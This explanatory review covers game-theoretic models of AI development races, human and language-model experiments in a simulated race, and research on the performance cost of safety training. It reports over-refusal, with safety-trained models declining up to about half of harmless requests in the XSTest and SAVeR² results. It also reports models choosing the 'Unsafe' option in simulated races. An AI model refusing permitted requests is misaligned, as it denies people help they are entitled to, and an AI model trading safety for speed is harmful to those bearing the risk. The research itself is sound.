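In the model, two companies see each other's progress and can set their speed anywhere from zero to one at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed $g$, which is less than one. There is no danger as long as safety knowledge can handle the leading system's capability. Beyond that level, a disaster can happen at any time and end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ with its own capability and shrink at rate $\beta$ with its rival's.

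The simplest case has a constant rate of danger $\lambda$ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Suppose both companies are level with each other and with safety. If they keep pace with safety, their profits grow at rate $g(\alpha-\beta)$ without risk. If they race, their profits grow at $\alpha-\beta$, but they may lose everything. At a discount rate of $r$, each unit of current profit is worth

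$$\text{pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} \qquad\qquad \text{racing: } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + \lambda}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when $\lambda \ge (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Below this cutoff, the danger is too small for the companies to sustain pacing. Above it, both would be better off pacing, but they may still race, because a company that slows down alone gives up growth without getting its rival to slow down. A leading company will slow down alone only if the danger exceeds a higher cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$.

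With $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$, values that Fudenberg and Koh use in an illustration, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.3 the companies race, and at 0.7 either pacing or racing can last, depending on what each expects of the other. At 1.2 they no longer race from every position, but a race can still continue if safety is very far behind, because the leader would lose too much growth by waiting for it to catch up.

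In the middle range, the threat of a race can keep both companies pacing. Each paces as long as the other does and races permanently once the other breaks away. This works poorly if developers can hide unreleased models, because a company that secretly races has a lasting lead by the time its rival finds out. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, with the values above and a discount rate of 3 per year, pacing holds at a danger of 0.7 only if rivals discover each other's progress within about two and a half months. At 0.9, discovery can take up to about seven months. These numbers are illustrative, but the need for early discovery explains why Fudenberg and Koh favour outside evaluators who work inside companies and can report on models before release.

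### How much of the racing comes from competition

A company might rush even without a prize for beating its rivals, because it wants its profits sooner and other people bear part of the danger. Gan (2026) tries to separate these motives in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which uses the same takeoff period and risk judgments as Gan's study of computing power. In it, three developers each choose what share of their computing power to put into capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three, and a developer that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

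Gan calculates how much a further month of delay must reduce the accumulated hazard before a developer accepts it. If one rule set the same research share for all developers, they would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.25%, just enough to make up for receiving their profits a month later. A racing developer requires

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where $N$ is the number of developers, $r$ the monthly discount rate, $\pi$ the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain, and $\kappa$ the importance of arriving early. With three developers, $r$ = 0.25%, $\kappa$ = 0.075 and $\pi$ = 0.5, this comes to about 8.3%. The desire for earlier profits supplies 0.25 points. Another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds. Competition for the prize supplies the remaining 7.5.

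The table shows how fast developers would go with each motive present or absent.

| Competition for the prize | Each developer ignores part of the hazard | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 75% |
| No | Yes | 0.33% | 12% |
| Yes | No | 3.1% | 33% |
| No | No (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Ending competition for the prize removes 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or 91%. But if developers already count all the hazard they add, ending competition removes only 27 of the 69 points, or 39%. Competition's share depends on which motive is removed first because the two motives multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard gives every benefit of speed, including the better chance of winning, three times as much weight relative to the hazard. The average share across the two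 orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the two shares fall to 69% and 20%, and their average falls to 44%.

These percentages depend on how Gan chose $\kappa$. Gan assumes that three rivals would put 50% of their computing power into research, then finds the value of $\kappa$ that makes this their best choice. At that value, a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. If arriving early mattered half as much, developers would put 8% into research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. If it mattered twice as much, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance would be 81%. Gan therefore shows how competition could produce such a race, but the calculation can't establish how much competition speeds up real developers.

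### When cheaper safety leads to more risk-taking

A safety technique that costs nothing can still make a race more dangerous. In the version of the first game where a careless company wins 55 times out of 100 against a careful one, both companies take care and the risk is 5%. Suppose researchers then publish a free technique that halves every risk, to 2.5% when both companies take care, 7.5% when only one does and 12.5% when neither does. If its rival is careful, a company can now expect 0.925 × 55 = 50.9 from cutting corners, more than the 48.75 from taking care. If its rival is careless, it can expect 43.75 from cutting corners and only 41.6 from taking care. Both companies therefore become careless, and the risk rises to 12.5%. With both careless, the technique would have to cut every risk by more than 80% to bring the danger below the original 5%.

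Gan finds a milder version of this effect. If each month of safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and developers kept their speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But developers respond by raising the research share of their computing power from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. They speed up because safer development leaves less danger for another month of delay to remove, which makes waiting less valuable to them. With larger improvements, up to a doubling, the speedup cancels as much as 34% of the reduction in risk.

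Requiring more safety work has a similar effect. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every developer spends on safety from 5% to 25%, developers take it from customers and also increase their research share to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would be 4% if developers also followed a common rule on research. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit speed, so in the model it can reduce risk but doesn't slow the race.

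Fudenberg and Koh conclude that faster safety progress makes restraint easier, which seems to contradict the previous result. In their model, faster progress raises $g$, the speed at which companies can grow without danger, so companies gain less by racing. When $\lambda$, the danger of running ahead of safety, is 0.3, companies with the profit rates given earlier race if $g$ is 0.5. If $g$ is 0.8, the cutoffs for $\lambda$ fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing becomes possible. A technique that makes running ahead less dangerous lowers $\lambda$ instead, which favours racing. The effect of a safety advance therefore depends on whether it makes careful development faster or careless development less dangerous.

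Subsidies can have similarly mixed effects. Jensen and colleagues find that cheap computing power for a single company can make a disaster as unlikely as anyone wants, if the subsidy is large enough. The company can then win easily and use its remaining computing power for safety. This assumes that the company wants better performance only to win. A small subsidy can do harm, because the company may use too much of it for performance while its rival cuts safety to keep up.

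If a government can halve the price of computing power for only one company, the best choice depends on how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. When it becomes moderately harder, Jensen and colleagues find it best to help the company that is already better at improving performance, which relieves the pressure on the leader. When it becomes much harder, helping nobody is best. Subsidising the more cautious company doesn't reliably work, because its rival may take more risks to catch up, which the cautious company wouldn't do if the rival got the subsidy. The case for helping the cautious company is clearer if only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is extremely easy.

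Jensen and colleagues ran their model under many sets of assumptions rather than proving these results, so exceptions are possible. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the work, suggests that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than an unconditional discount.

### Why the models disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a new competitor brings. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare industries with the same total resources, so each company has less when there are more of them. In Gan's model, each newcomer brings its own computing power. Two developers put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%. Here Gan assumes that, at the same speed, four developers together are no more dangerous than two. If every newcomer adds its own hazard, each developer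 may slow down as the number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tested, from one developer to five.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving every company more resources always speeds up AGI, but it makes AGI safer when there are few companies and more dangerous when there are many. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few competitors. Jensen and colleagues' result for identical companies depends instead on how quickly safety becomes harder, so the two papers could support different policies for the same industry.

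The models also differ on whether one company's restraint would spread. UChicago Harris reports that, in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company's credible commitment to go slower leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with what every surviving developer receives, and can speed up if it is small. When one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone.

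Researchers also disagree about whether knowing more about rivals makes developers safer. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that developers who know more about their position can create more danger. *Information Hazards in AI Races* explains that developers compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners to win if they discover that they are close. Fudenberg and Koh favour openness because the companies in their model can respond to what they see, unlike companies that choose only once. Gan considers the extreme case in which every developer immediately publishes all its capability findings. Nobody can then get ahead, and developers slow to the pace of the common rule. Gan acknowledges that, in practice, publication is delayed, leaves some research secret and also reaches foreign rivals.

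None of these papers measures how much a given safety measure reduces a developer's chance of winning, yet in the first game a change from 75% to 55% reverses the decision. Experiments with people and AI models can show how players respond to such odds, but the odds have to come from evidence about the market. The danger is just as uncertain. Gan's account of a race at 50% research fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12%, because no value of $\kappa$ then makes that share the developers' best choice. Jensen and colleagues note that researchers know far less about how safety improves with computing power than about how performance does.

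Companies also act on the risk they perceive, so a developer that thinks the risk is very low will race under conditions in which the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which know the true risk, would hold back. Most of these models concern disasters that ruin every competitor. But when a chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, its developer's rivals lose nothing and may gain a customer. Choi and colleagues' model comes closest to this case, because the maker of the only safe product takes the whole market. We can learn little from the other models about whether competition makes companies drop everyday precautions against such failures.

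## How people and AI models behave in simulated races

The theory of races assumes that each company works out which choice benefits it most and then makes it. People may not behave like this, so Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to race against each other and recorded their choices.

Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for online studies, 340 finished. Each received £2 for about 20 minutes, plus a bonus that depended on the results. Players were asked to act for a company in a technological race against one anonymous competitor.

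In each round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player one step forward and Unsafe one and a half steps. Each player also earns points:

| The player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Unsafe therefore earns 1.4 points more, whatever the rival does. The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine. The player who has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2, or each player gets 50 if they tie.

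The danger comes at the end. A player who wins or ties may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this is

$$q = p_{\max} \times \frac{n_U}{T}$$

where $n_U$ is the number of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, $T$ is the total number of rounds and $p_{\max}$ is the maximum risk. If the maximum is 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe once in five rounds has a 12% chance of a setback. The loser faces no setback and keeps the points from each round. Fernández Domingos and Han set the maximum at 60% for some pairs and 90% for others. After seeing those results, they added pairs with a maximum of 10%.

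### Why falling behind makes Safe more costly

Suppose Ann chooses Safe in the first round and Ben chooses Unsafe. Ann earns 0.6 points and Ben 2.4, and Ben leads by half a step. Both choose Safe in the next three rounds, so after four rounds Ann has taken 4 steps and Ben 4.5. The maximum risk is 60%, the race will end after the fifth round, and each expects the other to choose Safe again.

If Ann chooses Safe, she loses the race and keeps 4.6 points. If she chooses Unsafe, she catches Ben and shares the prize. She then has 56 points and a 12% chance of losing them, so she expects 49.3. Ben is already winning and expects 93.6 points if he chooses Safe. Choosing Unsafe would double his risk to 24% for 1.4 more points. The table compares Ann and Ben with a player who is level with their opponent because both chose Safe in all four earlier rounds.

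| Position before the fifth round | Expected points from Safe | Expected points from Unsafe | Cost of choosing Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a step ahead | 93.6 | 81.9 | −11.7 |
| Level | 55.0 | 93.6 | 38.6 |
| Half a step behind | 4.6 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

Real players don't know which round is the last, so their choice is less stark. It is also less stark when a player can't catch up. If Ben chooses Unsafe in the fifth round, Ann loses whatever she does, and choosing Safe lowers her score by only 1.4 points. But she still has no reason to choose Safe, because losers face no setback.

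Over a whole race with a 60% maximum, two players who always choose Safe expect 59 points each, and two who always choose Unsafe expect 27.2 each. A player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe expects only 5.4. If these are the only two strategies, each player does best by matching the other. When the maximum is 10%, two Unsafe players expect 61.2 points each, slightly more than two Safe players, so choosing Safe lowers even the pair's combined score.

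### What people chose

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to matter. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70, but this choice did not predict how often they chose Unsafe.

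The higher share at 10% is weak evidence that people respond to risk. The pairs in the 10% group played later than the others, and 69% of the players in that group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference is no longer statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The rival's last move was a better predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had chosen Unsafe, enough to turn a 50% chance into 70%. Part of this may come from differences between pairs, because two bold players will often choose Unsafe even if neither is reacting to the other. Another regression, which gave each pair its own baseline, reduced the odds ratio from about 1.9 to 1.3 for players who had just chosen Safe and were about level with their rivals. The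 lower ratio narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds that a player would switch to Unsafe were about 34% higher for each step the player was behind. This result is barely significant, and it loses significance if the regression omits each player's first-round choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates point the other way, and those further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. Unsafe moves also put players ahead, so a player's position partly reflects how willing that player already was to take risks.

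Fernández Domingos and Han found the patterns for rivals and position only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating these patterns as causal. Earlier experiments they cite offer some support, since people in contests took greater risks when they had little chance of winning.

### A simplified evolutionary model

To interpret these choices, Fernández Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies. Two of them always choose Safe or always choose Unsafe. The other two copy the rival's last move, but one starts with Safe and the other with Unsafe. In a simulated population of 100, players compare their expected points and tend to adopt the more successful strategy. A player using strategy $B$ switches to $A$ with probability

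$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(f_A - f_B)}}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the expected points and $\beta$ measures how strongly players respond to the difference. Occasionally a player picks a strategy at random.

When $\beta$ is 2, players respond strongly. The most common strategy becomes always choosing Unsafe at a maximum risk of 10%, choosing Unsafe first and then copying the rival at 60%, and choosing Safe first and then copying the rival at 90%. Always choosing Safe does badly at every risk level, because a rival can choose Unsafe once, copy Safe from then on and win by half a step with little risk.

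The Safe start succeeds at 90% only because the rules exempt losers from setbacks. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, a player who starts with Safe falls half a step behind, chooses Unsafe in every later round and never catches up. This player earns 16.6 points on average with no chance of a setback, while the winner averages only 11.8. A real company that cuts corners, by contrast, can cause an accident even when it isn't in the lead.

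When $\beta$ is 2, the model predicts that players choose Unsafe about 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels, which is nothing like what people did. The model fits best when $\beta$ is 0.01. At that value, a player has only a 62% chance of adopting a strategy that earns 50 points more, compared with 50% for one that earns no more. The model therefore matches people's behaviour mainly by making choices nearly random. None of the four strategies depends on a player's position, so the model can't be used to test whether falling behind matters.

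### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

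The next table shows how often people and five of the models chose Unsafe at each maximum risk. The figures for people leave out the first round, and each figure for a model comes from only ten races.

| Maximum risk | People | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
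| 60% | 55.8% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose, while the two GPT models showed no such trend. Claude Opus 5 changed its choices the most, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's next choice, predicted very little about the model's. Of the seven models, Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern.

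People also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven groups and found people in every group, while all of Claude Opus 5's races fell into two. Part of this difference is to be expected, because running one model 60 times is more like asking one person 60 times than asking 60 people.

Pham and colleagues then ran races between three, four and five copies of the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16.2%, 26.8% and 21.9% of the time as the number of players rose, and GPT-5.4-nano 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0%. These figures don't isolate the effect of more competitors, because the points also change. If $k$ of $N$ players choose Safe, each of them earns

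$$\frac{4}{k + 1.5(N-k)} - 1$$

in that round. When two players both choose Safe, each earns 1 point, but when five players all choose Safe, each loses 0.2. Unsafe also earns less in larger races, and its advantage over Safe shrinks slightly, from 1.4 points against one Safe rival to about 1.3 against four.

In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33.1% of the time when it was last and 19.7% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which resembles the claim about people who fall behind. The pattern reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63.2% of the time and players in last place 50.2%. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because players who often choose Unsafe take the lead. Position made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano's choices.

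The description of the executive mattered far more than position. Replacing the most cautious of six descriptions with the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave in a company that gave it different instructions.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this closely only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that is not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22.2% of the time. When Pham and colleagues told the same game through eight different stories, the model chose Unsafe between zero and about a third of the time, depending on the story.

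### What such games can show about companies

The experiment with people offers evidence about how they respond to a competitor when the prize and the penalty for choosing Safe are fixed. Choosing Safe always meant giving up half a step and 1.4 points per round, so the results can't show whether people would choose it more often if they gave up less. Everyone played against a rival, so the experiment also doesn't measure how much competition adds to risk-taking.

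Fernández Domingos and Han also chose to make Unsafe exactly 50% faster, and a lead of half a step is enough to win the whole prize. A company that skips a month of testing doesn't know how much sooner it will finish or how many customers a small lead will bring. If the true advantage is small or uncertain, falling slightly behind puts much less pressure on the company than it does on Ann.

The setback in the game hurts only the player who took the risk. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time, and a company that bears only part of the harm has more reason to take the same risk. But people may hold back when a mistake would injure someone else, which this experiment doesn't test. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) uses a ten-round game with a collective risk, although its players are language models.

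The £2 prize is too small to show how people choose when their jobs or savings are at stake. Each participant also decides alone, within two minutes, and can't talk to the competitor. A company has managers, lawyers and safety staff who may disagree, and it may negotiate with rivals or answer to a regulator. Some of these differences would make a company more careful than the participants, while pressure from investors could make it less careful.

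Role-playing games include more of this detail. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which participants explore how AI might develop over the coming years. The paper's conclusions come from structured interviews with the game's three senior facilitators, so they are informed judgements about what tends to happen rather than measurements of how often players give up safety for speed.

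## How safety training changes model performance

In the simulated races, the experimenters decided what a player lost by choosing Safe. With a real model, researchers have to measure the loss, which they do by comparing the model's scores on tasks unrelated to safety, such as maths or translation, before and after safety training.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the loss on reasoning tasks as

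$$T = \max\big(0,\ J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters before safety training, $\theta$ for its parameters afterwards, and $J$ for its average score. One of their models, with 7 billion parameters, averaged 65.50% on five tests before training and 64.82% afterwards, a loss of 0.68 percentage points. A model with 14 billion parameters improved from 73.35% to 73.84%. The formula counts its loss as zero, whereas the plain subtraction given earlier would give a negative tax.

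Averages can hide losses on particular tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but this barely shows in its average across five tests. Results on small tests can also mislead. AIME 2024, a maths competition, has only 30 questions, so the larger model's rise from 66.67% to 70.00% comes from one more correct answer. That answer adds 0.67 points to the model's five-test average, which rose by less than that overall.

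### Early measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test at Anthropic. The researchers mainly tested the effect of putting a prompt before each task, and didn't train their models on safety data. The prompt contained 14 invented conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. On two sets of programming problems, small models did much worse with the prompt, apparently because it confused them, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better with it.

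The prompt slightly lowered scores at every model size on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but changing the question format affected scores far more. Askell and colleagues warned that stronger alignment measures might still reduce performance.

OpenAI found such a drop in performance when it trained InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three training steps. First, contractors wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. Next, they ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. In the last step, called reinforcement learning, GPT-3 wrote new answers, the second model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely.

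The training lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by also training the model, at each step of reinforcement learning, to predict passages from GPT-3's original training text. The table gives scores for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, when each question came with a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | After reinforcement learning | With pretraining text mixed in |
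|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The benefit of the mixing depends on how testers ask the questions. Without worked examples, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the mixing raised it only to 15.2. OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy on a smaller model, a penalty for diverging from the original GPT-3, but it didn't repair the losses even at 100 times its usual strength.

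OpenAI recovered performance by mixing in pretraining text, which doubled the training time. The reinforcement learning run for the largest model still used only about 1.6% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, though this figure leaves out staff, contractors and experimental runs.

Researchers outside a company often can't use this remedy because they don't have the pretraining text. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared alternatives on OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model (anyone can download its parameters). They trained it to be helpful and harmless by having it write several answers to each request and learn from the highest-scoring one.

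As Lin and colleagues trained the model to a higher alignment score, its reading and translation got steadily worse. Its answers to common-sense questions improved at first and then declined. The loss in performance therefore depended on how far they took the training. Stopping early, limiting changes to the parameters and several other remedies reduced the loss, but also reduced the gain in alignment.

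The best compromise came from averaging the model's parameters from before and after training:

$$\theta_{\text{average}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

If a parameter was 0.4 before training and 0.8 afterwards, an $\alpha$ of one half sets it to 0.6. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both alignment and the other skills. Lin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of task need similar basic features, such as a good representation of words, and that the averaged layers combine what the two versions learned. Using a different $\alpha$ for each part of the model improved the trade-off further but didn't remove the alignment tax.

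Lin and colleagues also had access to OpenLLaMA's pretraining text, so they could compare averaging with mixing. They mixed in up to four times as much pretraining text as alignment data, which was still only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Averaging did better on two of the three kinds of test.

### What reasoning models lose

Many recent models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* notes that developers build these reasoning models from chat models that already work well. The extra training can undo the chat model's safety training, and developers then have to make the model safe again without weakening its new reasoning ability.

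Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effects of safety training on three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters, all built from the same chat model. They trained each model on one of two safety datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed line of thinking and a flat refusal. SafeChain pairs them with long chains of reasoning, written by another model, that end in a safe answer. Each dataset had about 1,000 examples, which the models went through five times.

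Huang and colleagues measured safety by asking 1,000 harmful questions and having a moderation model judge the answers. The table gives the full results for s1.1-32B, their main model. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and MATH500 contains 500 maths problems.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
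| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Training on the DirectRefusal dataset nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered reasoning accuracy by 31 points, more than reasoning training had raised it. Training on the SafeChain dataset lowered accuracy by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

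Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA. DirectRefusal again lowered their scores by about 15 points each and cut harmful answers to 6.3% or less. SafeChain was less consistent. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points without making it safer, as harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, lost only 1 point, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%.

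SafeChain's examples also came from a DeepSeek-R1 model. Huang and colleagues therefore suspected that safety data harms performance less when it resembles what the model would write anyway. If so, a developer could reduce the harm by rewording the examples.

### Rewriting the safety data

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, developed a method based on this suspicion. They start with an existing safety dataset and ask the model they want to train to restate each chain of reasoning, then each final answer, in its own words. If a rewrite exceeds 5,000 tokens (word fragments) or comments on the instructions instead of following them, they replace it with the original text. They then train the model on the resulting dataset in the usual way.

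Xie and colleagues tested this on s1.1-7B with the DirectRefusal, STAR-1 and R1-ACT datasets. Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of harmful requests.

| Safety data | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe answers, original wording | Safe answers, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
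| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting recovered most of the loss on DirectRefusal, over half of it on R1-ACT and much less on STAR-1, but the models still scored 9 to 16 points below the original. With DirectRefusal, rewriting also weakened the safety training a little, and the share of safe answers to requests designed to trick the model fell from 98.8% to 91.2%. Weaker safety training can't be the whole reason the loss shrank, though, because with R1-ACT the reasoning score doubled while the share of safe answers stayed the same.

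The loss also depends on how much of the data the model has rewritten. With 600 examples, reasoning accuracy was 29.0% when none were rewritten and 66.4% when all were. Rewriting may change the length and variety of the examples as well as how closely they match the model's own style, so these results don't show which change matters most.

In another test, Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters and left the rest of the model unchanged. Training on the original DirectRefusal examples had almost no effect and left the model no safer. After training on the rewritten examples, the model gave safe answers 98.7% of the time and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly higher than before safety training.

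A model can pass such tests and still refuse too many harmless requests. Just ten DirectRefusal examples in their original wording raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, which suggests that the model could already distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones. But the model also began to refuse almost half of the harmless questions in XSTest, which only sound dangerous, when it had previously answered all of them.

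### Training safety and reasoning together

Sun and colleagues' method, SAVeR², changes the training procedure as well as the data. They first use 100 examples to teach the model to assess whether a request is dangerous before answering it. They then select training problems of medium difficulty, because a model learns little from problems it already solves, and training on a random selection can become unstable.

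The main stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model's response to each harmful request receives four separate scores. These reward reasoning that examines the danger, the absence of harmful material in both the reasoning and the answer, agreement between the two, and a refusal that offers useful and safe advice. Another model, GPT-4o, assigns the scores using guidelines written for each request. In the same stage, the model being trained practises maths and programming, and a computer checks its maths answers or runs its code. Sun and colleagues call all of these rewards "verifiable", but the safety scores still depend on GPT-4o's judgement.

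Safety and reasoning can pull the model's parameters in different directions. At each step, training calculates $g_s$, the change that would most improve safety, and $g_r$, the change that would most improve reasoning. If they don't conflict, it applies both. If they do, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r\rVert^2}\, g_r$$

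Suppose a model has only two parameters. The best change for safety is $(3, -1)$ and the best change for reasoning is $(0, 1)$. Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives $3 \times 0 + (-1) \times 1 = -1$, which is negative, so the two changes conflict. The formula turns the safety change into $(3, 0)$. It keeps the change to the first parameter and drops the one to the second, which would have harmed reasoning.

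Sun and colleagues prove that this correction prevents any loss of reasoning when the training steps are very small. For the larger steps used in practice, they prove only that the loss is limited. The proof also applies only to the kind of reasoning problems used in training. To preserve more of the safety change, the method favours reasoning problems that conflict least with that change, so it may give the least protection to the skills that safety training damages most.

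The results are much better than those of plain safety training. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on eight safety measures rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, while its reasoning average fell by 0.68 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a single safety score reached 78.7% on safety and lost 3.75 points on reasoning.

The correction accounts for only part of this advantage. Removing it lowered the model's score from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on LiveCodeBench. The model had scored 39.8% on LiveCodeBench before safety training, so most of the loss in programming remained even with the correction.

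Over-refusal was a larger problem. The original model declined 4.7% of harmless requests on three tests, and SAVeR² raised this to 47.7%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to training and rewarded helpful answers to them, the rate fell to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety. The reasoning scores above appear to come from the version that declined 47.7% of harmless requests, because the safety scores published with them match that version. How often live products refuse depends on their filters as well as their training.

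These methods avoid some of the performance loss but take more work to develop. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight graphics processors, whereas SAVeR² requires maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, harmless requests, grading guidelines, and a second model to grade thousands of answers.

### When training makes a product better

Standard tests cover only some of what customers want from a model. Ouyang and colleagues found that about 57% of the customer requests in their data were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while only about 18% were for answering questions and classifying text. InstructGPT lost points mainly on tasks that mattered less to those customers.

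The training helped a great deal on the kinds of request customers made. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. On tasks that required the model to use only the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters who had played no part in the training had much the same preferences, so the model hadn't simply learned the tastes of the people who trained it.

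Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. A company that cares only about profit would therefore adopt alignment training.

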